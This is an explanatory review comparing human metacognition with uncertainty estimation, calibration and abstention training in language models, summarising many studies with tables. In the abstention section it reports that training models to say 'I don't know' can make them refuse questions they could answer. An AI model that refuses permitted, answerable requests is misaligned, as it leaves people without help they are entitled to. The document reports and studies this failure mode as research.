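Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to a different kind of judgment. They showed the model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. They trained some versions of the model on these comparisons, counting the question with the higher consistency score as the correct choice, and trained other versions to rate single answers.

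Training a model to estimate the chance that its answer is right did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it to choose did not reliably improve its estimates. This is despite the fact that a model that can accurately give one answer an 80% chance of being right and another a 40% chance seems to have all it needs to choose between the two questions. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's average results on medicine, law and misconceptions. The last column shows how often the model chose the question with the higher consistency score, where random guessing would give 0.5.

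| Training | Rating: AUC | Rating: calibration error | Comparing: agreement with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Comparing only | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The model never saw a percentage while training on comparisons, so its calibration unsurprisingly did not improve. It could still have used what it had learned to give higher ratings to its more reliable answers, but it did not. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that it learned rating and comparing as separate routines instead of using a single sense of uncertainty for both.

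The failure may also come from the timing of the judgments. In the rating task, the model gave its confidence after writing its answer, whereas in the comparison task it chose between the questions before answering either. The rating was therefore a retrospective confidence judgment and the comparison a prediction. In students, even different kinds of prediction correlate only weakly. Having the model answer both questions before comparing them would show how much of the failure comes from timing.

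People can compare their confidence in different kinds of judgment well, at least between the senses. Mazancieux and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made two decisions and then chose the one more likely to be right. They compared a decision about a sound with one about an image as precisely as they compared two decisions within the same sense. This suggests that people have a common scale of confidence for sight and hearing, although there is no similar evidence for a scale shared by perception and memory.

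Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks improved both, and it did better at each than the versions trained only on that task. Training Llama on both tasks improved its ratings but made its comparisons worse. On the three new subjects, Llama's agreement with the consistency scores was 0.66 after training on both tasks and 0.69 after training on comparisons alone.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages a model to develop a partly shared representation of its uncertainty. They compare this with research on people, including *Unity and diversity of metacognition* by Lehmann, Hagen and Ettinger (2022), which found both shared and specialized components in how people judge their memory, perception and actions. But joint training gives a model practice in both tasks on which researchers then test it, so it could do well on both without a shared representation. A better test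 would use a kind of judgment the model had not practiced. Steyvers and colleagues propose several for future research, such as declining to answer or detecting an error.

### What the right answers contributed

The training used the answer key only to convert consistency scores into success rates. To test what this step added, Steyvers and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4.1-mini to state the consistency score itself. If nine out of ten answers agreed, the model's target was about 90%, no matter how often such answers were right.

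| Test questions | AUC, consistency score as target | AUC, success rate as target | Calibration error, consistency score | Calibration error, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| School mathematics | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| General knowledge | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The answer key greatly improved calibration but made no significant difference to discrimination. This makes sense because converting the scores changes the numbers but mostly keeps their order. If the model is right more often on questions with nine matching answers than on questions with eight, the questions with nine still get a higher target after the conversion. The model learned to rank its answers from its own consistency, and the answer key supplied the percentage for each level of consistency.

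With a single response to each question, the trained model performed nearly as well as the consistency scores its teachers had obtained by asking every question ten times. On the same test questions, the consistency scores had an AUC of 0.71 in academic subjects, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.79 in general knowledge, while the trained model reached 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83. Developers can therefore collect the repeated answers once, during training, rather than each time someone asks a question.

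The small random changes to the targets increased the number of different confidence values GPT-4.1-mini used on the general-knowledge questions from 12 to 81, but neither calibration nor discrimination improved measurably. Wang and colleagues found that a narrow range of ratings can hold back reinforcement learning, but a wider range does not in itself make the ratings more informative about whether the answers are correct.

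Like any method that counts repeated answers, this training cannot expose an error that the model makes every time, because a wrong answer that appears in all ten attempts gets the same target as a right answer that does.

### Training on accuracy and learning consistency

Training a model directly on its accuracy may not avoid this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models this way in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, and the models' predictions on unfamiliar questions still followed consistency.

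They used multiple-choice questions and had the models answer without reasoning. This allowed them to read off the probability that a model gave to each option, so they didn't have to sample many answers. The accuracy of a model on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Its output consistency was

output consistency = 1 − H/log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If the model gives every option the same probability, output consistency is 0. If it gives one option a probability of 100%, output consistency is 1. The formula makes no reference to the right answer, as this example with four options shows.

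| Probability of the right option | Probability of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues adjusted each model and trained a probe of its internal activity to predict the original model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They used one set of medical questions, plus academic and arithmetic sets that each came in four-option and ten-option versions, for five sets in all. They held out whole topics for testing. For example, models trained on other areas of medicine had to predict how well they would do in ophthalmology.

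Before training, the models' written confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the probe's predictions correlated 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics. Some of this difference may come from using a probe instead of written confidence, but the predictions were clearly useful.

The models' predictions went wrong mainly on questions the models answered confidently but incorrectly. Yax and colleagues plotted the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, against its accuracy on medical questions and found a U-shaped curve. Predictions were high where the model gave the right option a high probability and lower where it was unsure, but they rose again on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero.

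The reason is that a model scores close to zero only when it strongly favors a wrong answer. With four options, a model that knows nothing about a question gives the right answer a probability of about 25%, not 1%. When a model strongly favors a wrong answer, its output consistency is high, and its predicted accuracy was high too. On these medical questions, the predictions correlated 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

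The result for arithmetic was the opposite. After Qwen3.5-9B trained on other arithmetic problems, its predictions on the held-out ones correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency, so it could predict even its confident errors. But the training problems resembled the held-out ones much more than the rest of medicine resembles ophthalmology. The held-out problems were multiplications by a single digit, and the training problems included harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions with equally small numbers.

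### How far the training reaches

To test whether this similarity mattered, Yax and colleagues took each model trained on one of the five sets and tested it on the other four. The table shows the average correlation of each model's predictions with accuracy minus their correlation with output consistency. A positive number means the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
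|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five sets | −0.13 |

Models trained on arithmetic could recognize their confident errors in arithmetic, but this ability did not carry over to academic or medical questions. On those questions, they relied on a more general signal, which was how settled their answer was.

Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each test question was to the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The less similar the questions were, the more closely predictions followed output consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

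Distance from the training set may not be the whole explanation. About 62% of the test questions were arithmetic, and a model can probably predict many of its arithmetic mistakes from the kind of operation and the size of the numbers. Its medical mistakes may be harder to predict from such simple features. Comparing medical questions at different distances from the training set would test the effect of distance better than comparing medicine with arithmetic.

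The order in which the models learned supports the idea that they used two kinds of information. Early in training, their predictions of their own accuracy began to follow the consistency of their outputs. On the academic and medical sets, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but their predictions on held-out topics still followed consistency. They seem to have memorized how well they did on particular questions, which didn't help them with new ones.

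The position of the probe also mattered. Output consistency depends on the probabilities a model calculates at its final stage, so a probe there might simply have reflected that consistency. Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The predictions still followed output consistency, but on arithmetic they largely lost their closer link with accuracy.

The experiment used fairly small models. Yax and colleagues give their size as 3 to 9 billion parameters, though their list includes Phi-4, which has 14 billion. They also compressed the models to fit on one graphics processor. Larger models that reason before answering may be able to catch some confident errors by trying a second method, as a student might when checking an equation. The predictions also came from a probe, so they may differ from the confidence a model would write out. However, Yax and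 colleagues cite work by Dharshan Kumaran (2026) suggesting that written confidence, too, follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than its correctness.

Output consistency is a useful shortcut. It was the signal that still worked on new subjects and, like self-consistency in people, it is a good guide wherever firm answers are usually right.

### A general cue and a local record

Yax and colleagues describe the two signals as first-person and third-person metacognition. The first-person signal is output consistency, a property of the model's own state that is available for any question. The third-person signal is what the model has learned about how well it does at a task such as multiplication, which an outside observer could also learn by watching it work.

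People seem to judge their own knowledge in both a general and a subject-specific way. On Koriat's self-consistency account, a student feels sure when the considerations that come to mind agree, which can happen in any subject. She can also learn from her marks that she tends to get organic chemistry wrong even when she feels sure. She can then doubt a chemistry answer that seems certain, but she learns little about how she will do in history.

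How far a student should apply a judgment of her ability in one subject to another depends on how similar the subjects are. Rouault and colleagues note that a good skier could reasonably expect to be good at ice-skating, but not at remembering a to-do list. They suggest that people use their confidence in one area as a starting point for judging themselves in others. This helps when the tasks are similar but can do harm when taken too far. People with depression, for example, tend to generalize more from a failure in one area to the rest of their lives.

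People may also combine the two kinds of information differently from task to task. Bavard (2025) found that in memory tasks, people's estimates of their own overall performance reflected both how accurate they had been and how confident they had felt about individual answers. In perceptual tasks, the estimates depended mainly on confidence.

The comparison with models is limited because people's confidence also draws on other cues, such as how quickly an answer came. The studies also used different measures. Yax and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are at one moment, whereas Caziot and Mamassian's experiments on vision measured how likely people were to make the same decision again.

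Researchers could test the comparison directly by asking students the same chemistry and history questions twice, several weeks apart, and having them rate their confidence each time. Before the second test, the students would learn how often their confident answers on each chemistry topic had been right, but would not see the correct answers. They would get no such feedback in history. If students resemble the models, they should become less confident in the wrong chemistry answers they repeat, at least on topics where their confident answers were often wrong, but remain just as confident in the wrong history answers they repeat.

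## Does better self-judgment lead to better learning and better decisions?

Knowing which chapters she has misunderstood helps a student only if she rereads them and understands them better the second time. Most research examines only the student's judgment of what she knows. According to *Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* (2012), an editorial in an education journal, few experiments had examined how these judgments guide study, and fewer still had also measured what students learned.

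Early evidence for a benefit was weak. In several studies, people who judged their memory more accurately remembered no more than others did. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003), in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, pointed out that one such experiment gave every item the same study time, so participants could not act on their judgments. Thiede and colleagues designed an experiment in which students could act on them.

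### Choosing what to reread

Sixty-six students in Chicago read six encyclopedia texts of 1,100 to 1,600 words each. One group wrote five keywords for each text after reading all six, another wrote them right after each text, and a third wrote none. Everyone then rated how well they understood each text and took a test with six questions per text. They learned their total score but not their score on each text. They could then reread as many texts as they liked before a second, longer test.

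The students who wrote keywords after a delay predicted their first test scores much more accurately than those who wrote them immediately or not at all. They also chose more consistently to reread the texts they had rated lowest. The gamma correlation between a text's rating and the choice to reread it was −0.79 in this group, where −1 would mean always choosing the lowest-rated texts. It was −0.35 for students who wrote keywords immediately and −0.36 for those who wrote none.

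| Keywords | Texts reread | First test: texts later reread | First test: other texts | Second test: reread texts | Second test: other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay | 2.6 | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Immediately | 2.3 | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| None | 2.9 | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

The three groups did about equally well on the first test and reread about the same number of texts. On the new questions in the second test, the delayed group got 66% right, compared with 51% and 55% for the others. All the students chose what to reread just after taking a test, so they had fresh evidence of where they were weak. Yet two of the groups chose texts on which they had done only slightly worse than on the rest.

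Better choices probably explain only a small part of the gain. The students without keywords recovered 13 of the 56 points they had missed on the texts they reread, or about 23%. At that rate, the delayed group would have gained 17 points on its chosen texts, four more than the group without keywords. Averaged over all six texts, that advantage is less than two points, but the delayed group led by 11 on the new questions. It must also have learned more from its rereading. Perhaps trying to write keywords from memory showed students which parts of a text they had missed, so they knew what to look for when they reread it.

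*Metamemory monitoring and control following retrieval practice for text* (2014) reports that students who practiced recalling texts predicted their memory more accurately than students who reread them. Both groups used their predictions to decide how long to restudy, but restudying helped the recall group more. But the benefit is not guaranteed. When 75 undergraduates wrote summaries immediately, after a delay or not at all, their test scores did not differ detectably.

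### Stopping too soon

*Overconfidence Produces Underachievement* (Dunlosky and Rawson, 2012) examined how students decide when to stop studying. College students practiced recalling definitions of psychology terms and marked their own attempts. They practiced each term until they had marked it right three times, then took a final test two days later. The amount of practice therefore depended on their self-judgment, and a student who accepted a half-right definition would drop the term too early.

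Half the students marked their attempts against a standard that broke the correct definition into its separate ideas. The editorial *Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* reports that the most overconfident students were mainly those without the standard, and that they learned less. A second experiment suggested that neither the standard nor longer study accounted for this. The editorial attributes the difference to more thorough processing by the less overconfident students. That makes the result harder to interpret, because a student who thinks carefully about a definition may both mark herself more accurately and remember it better, in which case accurate marking would be a sign of good study as well as a cause of it.

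### Good judgments and poor study habits

Students generally respond sensibly to what they notice about their own learning. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013), in *Self-Regulated Learning*, report that students who try to recall items before restudying them almost always go back to the ones they failed to recall. They also tend to spend longer on difficult items, though they change this to suit their goal. Students asked to learn just six items out of 30 restudied a few of the easiest.

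Students stop studying items as soon as they believe they know them, even though recalling them again would strengthen their memory. A student who correctly judges that she can recall a word today can still make this mistake. To avoid it, she has to know that she may forget the word by next week and that recalling it again would help.

Students are often wrong about which study methods work. In experiments that Bjork and colleagues describe, 90% of participants did better when they spread out their practice than when they did it all at once. Afterwards, 72% said that doing it all at once had worked better, probably because it felt easier. In a survey of 472 students, about 70% of those who tested themselves did so to find out how well they knew the material, while only 18% said they learned more that way than by rereading. A student who tests herself only to check what she knows may stop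 once she has found out.

Research on children shows that accurate self-judgment and the ability to act on it can develop separately. In one experiment, six- and eight-year-olds knew which items were harder but did not study them longer, while ten- and twelve-year-olds did. In another experiment, fourth graders sensibly chose to reread the texts they thought they had understood least, but their judgments were so inaccurate that they often chose the wrong ones.

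The best learners are also not always the best judges of their own learning. In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues combined data from 2,406 people and found that those who learned well were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They recalled more of the items they had expected to forget. A fast learner may therefore need accurate judgments less than someone who has little time and forgets easily.

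Some psychologists have suggested that overconfidence helps young children by keeping them trying. In earlier research, the most overconfident children's scores held up better over the course of a memory task. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* reports the same pattern in 30 children aged six to eight, but attributes it to how researchers selected the groups and to regression to the mean.

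### What classroom programs add

Teachers often use learning journals, portfolios and rubrics (lists of what good work should contain) to make students monitor themselves. *Let Learners Monitor the Learning Content and Their Learning Behavior!* (Dignath, van Ewijk and colleagues, 2023) combined 32 studies of such tools, covering 3,492 participants. The tools raised achievement by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to put the average student who used one ahead of about 66% of the control group. The effects on self-regulated learning and motivation were smaller, at 0.19 and 0.17.

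This is good evidence that the tools help, but it does not show that they help by making self-judgments more accurate. The analysis measured achievement, study behavior and motivation, but not how well students' judgments matched their performance. The tools also do several things at once. A rubric shows a student what her teacher is looking for, and a journal with questions about her plans for the evening prompts her to make some. In some studies, teachers commented on the entries and let students revise their work. Most of these features could raise grades without making a student's judgments more accurate.

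Shorter studies had larger effects, although Dignath and colleagues had expected the opposite. If the tools worked mainly by building a skill, more practice should have increased the benefit. Longer studies may have had smaller effects because students tired of filling in journals.

Students in the University of Utah chemistry course scored about 4% higher than a comparison class, according to Science News Explores' *Knowing what you don't know can help your grades improve*. But the course's software also helped each student plan her studying around her worst topics. A student could follow that plan without being able to identify those topics herself, so the higher scores may not have come from better self-judgment.

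### Asking for a judgment can change memory

Asking someone how well she knows something can change what she remembers, which is called reactivity. *Do Immediate Judgments of Learning Alter Memory Performance?* (Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf, 2025) combined 344 effect sizes from 175 experiments with 15,079 adults. People who predicted their memory for each item right after studying it later remembered, on average, 0.22 standard deviations more than people who made no predictions. The average may be somewhat too high, because there were signs that journals had favored positive results.

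Judging helped with related word pairs (0.44) but slightly hurt memory for unrelated ones (−0.09). One explanation is that a student who judges a pair such as cow–milk thinks about how the words are connected, which strengthens the connection. With unrelated pairs, judging may only take time away from inventing a connection. This explanation fits an experiment in which judging helped students recall the second word of a related pair when they saw the first, but not when they had to list the words without a prompt.

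Judging can also help one kind of memory while harming another. In *Metamemory Judgments Have Dissociable Reactivity Effects on Item and Interitem Relational Memory*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) had students in Beijing study lists of 12 words, judging each word in half the lists. They were worse at putting the words back in order for the lists they had judged. In later experiments, judging made people better at recognizing the words themselves. Zhao and colleagues propose that concentrating on each word leaves less attention for how it fits into the list.

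A program that asks students to predict their scores might therefore improve learning without improving the predictions. Researchers can check for this by having one group make judgments without training. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault's experiment had this safeguard because all three groups rated their understanding. Research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that making judgments had little effect on memory for longer texts, so reactivity may matter less for a textbook chapter than for a vocabulary list.

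### When a confident error meets the right answer

Confident errors can be surprisingly easy to correct, although they are hard to detect. People who learn that an answer was wrong are more likely to answer correctly next time if they had been sure of it than if they had been guessing, a finding called the hypercorrection effect. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) tested the effect in a college horticulture course, after years of research that mostly used trivia questions in laboratories.

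People may correct errors they made confidently more readily than other errors because they pay closer attention to feedback that surprises them. Another explanation is that someone who is confident usually knows a good deal about the subject and may already half know the right answer. *Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* describes a test of this second explanation with schoolchildren (Metcalfe and Finn, 2012). The children also corrected confident errors more readily, but after learning that they were wrong, they often could not produce the right answer or even pick it from a list. Partial knowledge therefore explains less of the effect in children than in adults.

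Overconfidence is most harmful before a student gets feedback. A student who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia sees no reason to look it up, but if her teacher corrects her, she will probably remember the correction. Getting her to check the answers she is sure of may therefore be more useful than making her less sure of everything. If surprise is what helps her remember, lowering her confidence in general might even make the correction less memorable.

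Supervised fine-tuning only superficially resembles hypercorrection. Each training step changes each option's score in proportion to the gap between that option's probability and its target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% therefore gets a stronger push towards it than one that gives it 25%. But that probability also has further to rise, so this arithmetic doesn't make confident errors easier to correct.

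### Leaving an answer out

A student can also act on her doubts by leaving a question blank. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divided this decision into two steps. A person estimates how likely her best answer is to be right, then gives it only if the estimate passes a threshold, which should be higher when an error would have worse consequences.

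In one set of experiments, people answered every general-knowledge question and rated their confidence, then went through the questions again with the option to withhold answers. They followed their confidence very closely when deciding which answers to give. The answers they gave were more often right than when they had to answer everything, but they also withheld some right answers. When errors carried a heavier penalty, the answers they gave were even more accurate, but they withheld more right ones.

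A student who withholds the answers she is least sure of will withhold some right ones too, and how many depends on her discrimination, which is how well she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose three students would each get 60 out of 100 questions right if they answered them all, and each withholds the 40 answers she is least sure of.

| Discrimination | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Accuracy of the answers given |
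|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AUC 0.5) | 24 | 16 | 36 | 60% |
| Moderate (AUC 0.75) | 12 | 28 | 48 | 80% |
| Perfect (AUC 1) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100% |

The first student loses 24 right answers and becomes no more accurate, while the third loses none and no longer makes errors. Calibration affects how many answers a student withholds. If she is overconfident, too many of her answers will pass a 75% threshold, even if she ranks them well.

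Koriat and Goldsmith also used misleading questions, on which confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People still gave the answers they felt surest of, but many were wrong.

### Teaching children to say "I don't know"

Police officers and social workers who interview children need them to admit when they don't know an answer, because a guess can mislead an investigation. Saywitz and Moan-Hardie (1994), in *Reducing the Potential for Distortion of Childhood Memories*, taught seven-year-olds to resist misleading questions and to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. In their first experiment, the trained children made fewer errors on misleading questions. But they also said "I don't know" more often to ordinary questions, including some that untrained children answered correctly. A revised version of the training largely avoided this loss of correct answers.

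We would expect the first result if the children had mainly learned to be more cautious. Saying "I don't know" more often reduces errors, but unless children can tell which of their memories are reliable, it also reduces accurate testimony, which an interviewer who counts only errors will not notice.

Children can, to some extent, tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* describes research in which third and fifth graders took a science test and could withdraw answers they doubted. Both groups withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, and their ratings distinguished the two well, with gammas between 0.63 and 0.75. The third graders withdrew more right answers than the fifth graders did, perhaps because they set a stricter threshold for keeping an answer. For the younger children, practice with questions they can answer may be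 as important as practice in admitting ignorance.

### Training a model to abstain

The simplest way to teach a language model to abstain is to find training questions that it gets wrong and replace the answers with "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning on these examples reduces false answers, but the model often begins to refuse questions it could have answered. Zhu and colleagues (2025) identified two causes in *Utilize the Flow Before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. Two questions may look almost the same to the model even though it can answer only one, so training it to refuse the other can make it refuse both. The model's knowledge also changes during training, so it may become able to answer a question that it is still being trained to refuse.

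A student could have the second problem if she decided in September which topics she didn't know and never tested herself on them again. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to choose the examples that teach the model to refuse based on how its knowledge changes, as well as how certain and correct its original answers were.

Reinforcement learning can instead score the model's current answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

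Training only on questions that have answers can make a model less likely to abstain, because it is never rewarded for refusing. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. As with the child witnesses, the mix of questions matters, since too many unanswerable ones may make a model refuse too often.

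Making a model withhold answers without training it, as Kalai and colleagues did with their consistency check, also removes some right answers. Reports on abstention should therefore count both the right answers lost and the errors avoided, since a model that refused every question would look ideal if only errors were counted.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own performance

Most training methods that ask a model to rate its confidence use the ratings only to improve later ones. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also used the accuracy of a model's self-judgments to decide how strongly it should learn from its own responses (*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*).

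The goal was "faithful" confidence, meaning that a model's stated confidence should match how strongly its repeated answers agree. This differs from calibration because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is still faithful if it says it is very confident.

The model writes several responses to each question, with a confidence rating after every sentence. For each response, the researchers calculate F, the share of sentences whose rating is close enough to the model's consistency. They also ask the model to estimate this share. If its estimate is E, its self-judgment score is

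Z = 1 − (E − F)²

If a response is more faithful than the average for that question, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. Suppose 80% of the ratings in such a response are faithful. If the model estimates 70%, Z is 0.99 and that part of the signal nearly doubles. If it estimates 10%, Z is 0.51 and that part grows by about half. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so a model can't improve the signal for a poor response by correctly judging it to be poor.

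Liu and colleagues first taught models the format, then trained them on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten question sets. The table compares the full method with the same reinforcement learning without the multiplier. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The Brier score measures how far the model's consistency, not its stated confidence, is from its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
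|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Without multiplier | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | With multiplier | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Without multiplier | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With multiplier | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The multiplier made stated confidence more faithful in both models, and much more so in Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning had not helped on average. It barely changed accuracy. Thiede and colleagues' students got more questions right after they judged themselves more accurately and reread, but these models mainly learned to report their consistency.

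It is also unclear how much of the gain came from self-judgment. The multiplier is never less than 1, so it also gives the model's most faithful responses more weight than they have in ordinary training. Comparing it with a fixed multiplier of the same average size would show whether the accuracy of the model's self-judgment matters.

Liu and colleagues also used self-judgments to choose the training questions. Before training, the model answered the available questions, hedging where it was unsure, and rated from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers then trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Qwen scored 0.83 for faithfulness, compared with 0.76 when trained on random questions and 0.72 when trained on questions it had actually handled badly. Llama scored 0.84, compared with 0.79 when trained on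 the questions it had handled badly.

A student would rarely spend half her time on the material she thinks she knows best, but reinforcement learning needs some good responses to strengthen. In the Qwen comparison, accuracy was 57% after training on the self-selected questions but only 23% after training on random ones, far below the model's 55% before training. A drop this large may reflect an unstable training run as much as a poor choice of questions.

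### Which method comes nearest to a judgment of learning?

A judgment of learning is a student's prediction of how well she will do later, and she often uses it to decide what to study next. A model that abstains judges whether it can answer now. In Liu and colleagues' multiplier, the model evaluates a response it has already written. Their method of choosing questions is closer to a judgment of learning because the model's ratings affect later training, but the model rates how honestly it expressed its doubts, not how well it has learned.

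*MAGELLAN*, by Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), comes closest in how it uses self-judgment. It trains a language-model agent in a simple text world, with goals that range from picking up objects to growing plants and animals. Many of the goals are impossible, so the agent would waste much of its training if it chose goals at random.

From the agent's successes and failures, a small network learns to predict its chance of reaching each goal. The network uses the language model's own representation of the goal, so success in growing one plant can raise the prediction for another that the agent has never tried. The agent then estimates its recent learning progress:

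learning progress = |predicted chance of success now − predicted chance of success earlier|

Suppose the agent's predicted chance of success has stayed at 98% for one goal and at 0% for another, but has risen from 30% to 50% for a third. Its learning progress is zero for the first two and 0.2 for the third, so it mostly practices the third. If it always chose the goal with the lowest chance of success, it would keep trying the second, which is impossible. Gaven and colleagues found that only the agent that measured learning progress from such predictions fully mastered a large set of goals that changed during training.

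The rule resembles a theory of how people divide their study time. Bjork and colleagues describe evidence that students may study an item until they feel they are no longer making progress, then stop even if they have not mastered it. Under some conditions, students also start with the easiest items they have not yet learned.

The agent, however, uses different evidence than a student does. A student can judge how well she knows a word she has just studied by trying to recall it, even if she has never been tested on it. The agent infers its ability from its past results on the same goal and similar ones, as Kadavath and colleagues' models learned which questions they tended to get right. Its measure of progress is also based on past results, so it guides practice well only if recent progress is likely to continue.

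A wrong prediction can also keep the agent from discovering the error. If the agent concludes too early that it has stopped improving at a goal, it will seldom practice that goal and will collect little evidence that it can still improve, unless it sometimes chooses goals at random. Similarly, once Dunlosky and Rawson's overconfident students had dropped a definition, they did not try to recall it again until the final test.

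## Where does the comparison between a student and a model break down?

A student predicting on Monday how well she will do on Friday's test has to allow for what she will forget by then. A language model does not forget in this way, because its knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay the same until developers train it again. If it answers a question correctly six times out of ten on Monday, it will do about as well on Friday, as long as the prompt and settings are the same.

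*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) compared people with three of OpenAI's GPT models. In the experiment, 78 people read pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair was hard to follow at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." People rated from 1 to 10 how memorable it was, then saw 44 sentences and tried to pick out the 22 they had read. The models rated the same sentences. People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognize, but the models' ratings did not significantly predict this.

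Huff and Ulakci conclude that only humans can monitor memory item by item, but their experiment can't show this because the models had to predict what people would remember, not what the models themselves could answer. A reader knows whether her attention wandered or whether a name reminds her of an uncle. The models had no such information, as Huff and Ulakci acknowledge. Their estimates were also imprecise enough that every model's 95% confidence interval included the value estimated for people. The models may therefore have predicted better than the main result suggests.

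A fairer comparison would ask other people to predict what the readers would remember. Teachers have to make such predictions all the time, but researchers know much less about them than about people's judgments of their own memory, according to the review *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*.

When developers train a model to predict whether it will get a question right, they can measure its success rate on that question once and use that rate as the target until the model's weights change. A teacher has to keep retesting a student because what the student knows can change within days.

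### Does taking the test change the estimate?

A student who expected an easy exam may know it went badly before anyone has marked it. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested whether chatbots also learn from the experience of taking a test. After a short practice round, people and chatbots predicted how many items they would get right. They then did the task without seeing the answers and estimated how many they had got right. The task was to guess what 20 rough sketches showed, answer 22 trivia questions, or answer 30 questions about an unnamed university. The table gives the average distance between the estimate and the actual score, in items.

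| | Sketches: before | Sketches: after | Trivia: before | Trivia: after | University: before | University: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 | 2.36 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 | 3.67 | 3.39 | 3.42 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 | 13.47 | 4.94 | 6.65 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | – | 2.15 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 2.50 | 2.07 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

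Gemini recognized fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but afterwards it estimated that it had recognized 14. Over the ten comparisons, the chatbots' estimates became significantly worse six times and better three times. People's estimates clearly improved on the sketches. Their improvement on the university questions fell just short of significance, and they did not improve on the trivia, where their final estimate was 9.7 right answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin.

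Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots lack what Koriat called mnemonic cues, such as the feeling of struggling for an answer. This is probably too strong, because Haiku improved both times, and the research on Gemma 3's internal activity found that answering leaves information that later affects the model's stated confidence. These chatbots may have had useful evidence from answering but failed to use it when they estimated a total.

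Later models also learn unevenly, even when they see their results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the contracts were chosen so that it could complete about half of them. The models saw how their earlier contracts had turned out, but by the ninth, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

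The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless earned much more as they went on, mainly because they turned down more work. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average. If it accepts half and completes 60% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = $0.10 per contract offered. This gain requires no improvement in discrimination, which improved only slightly in these models.

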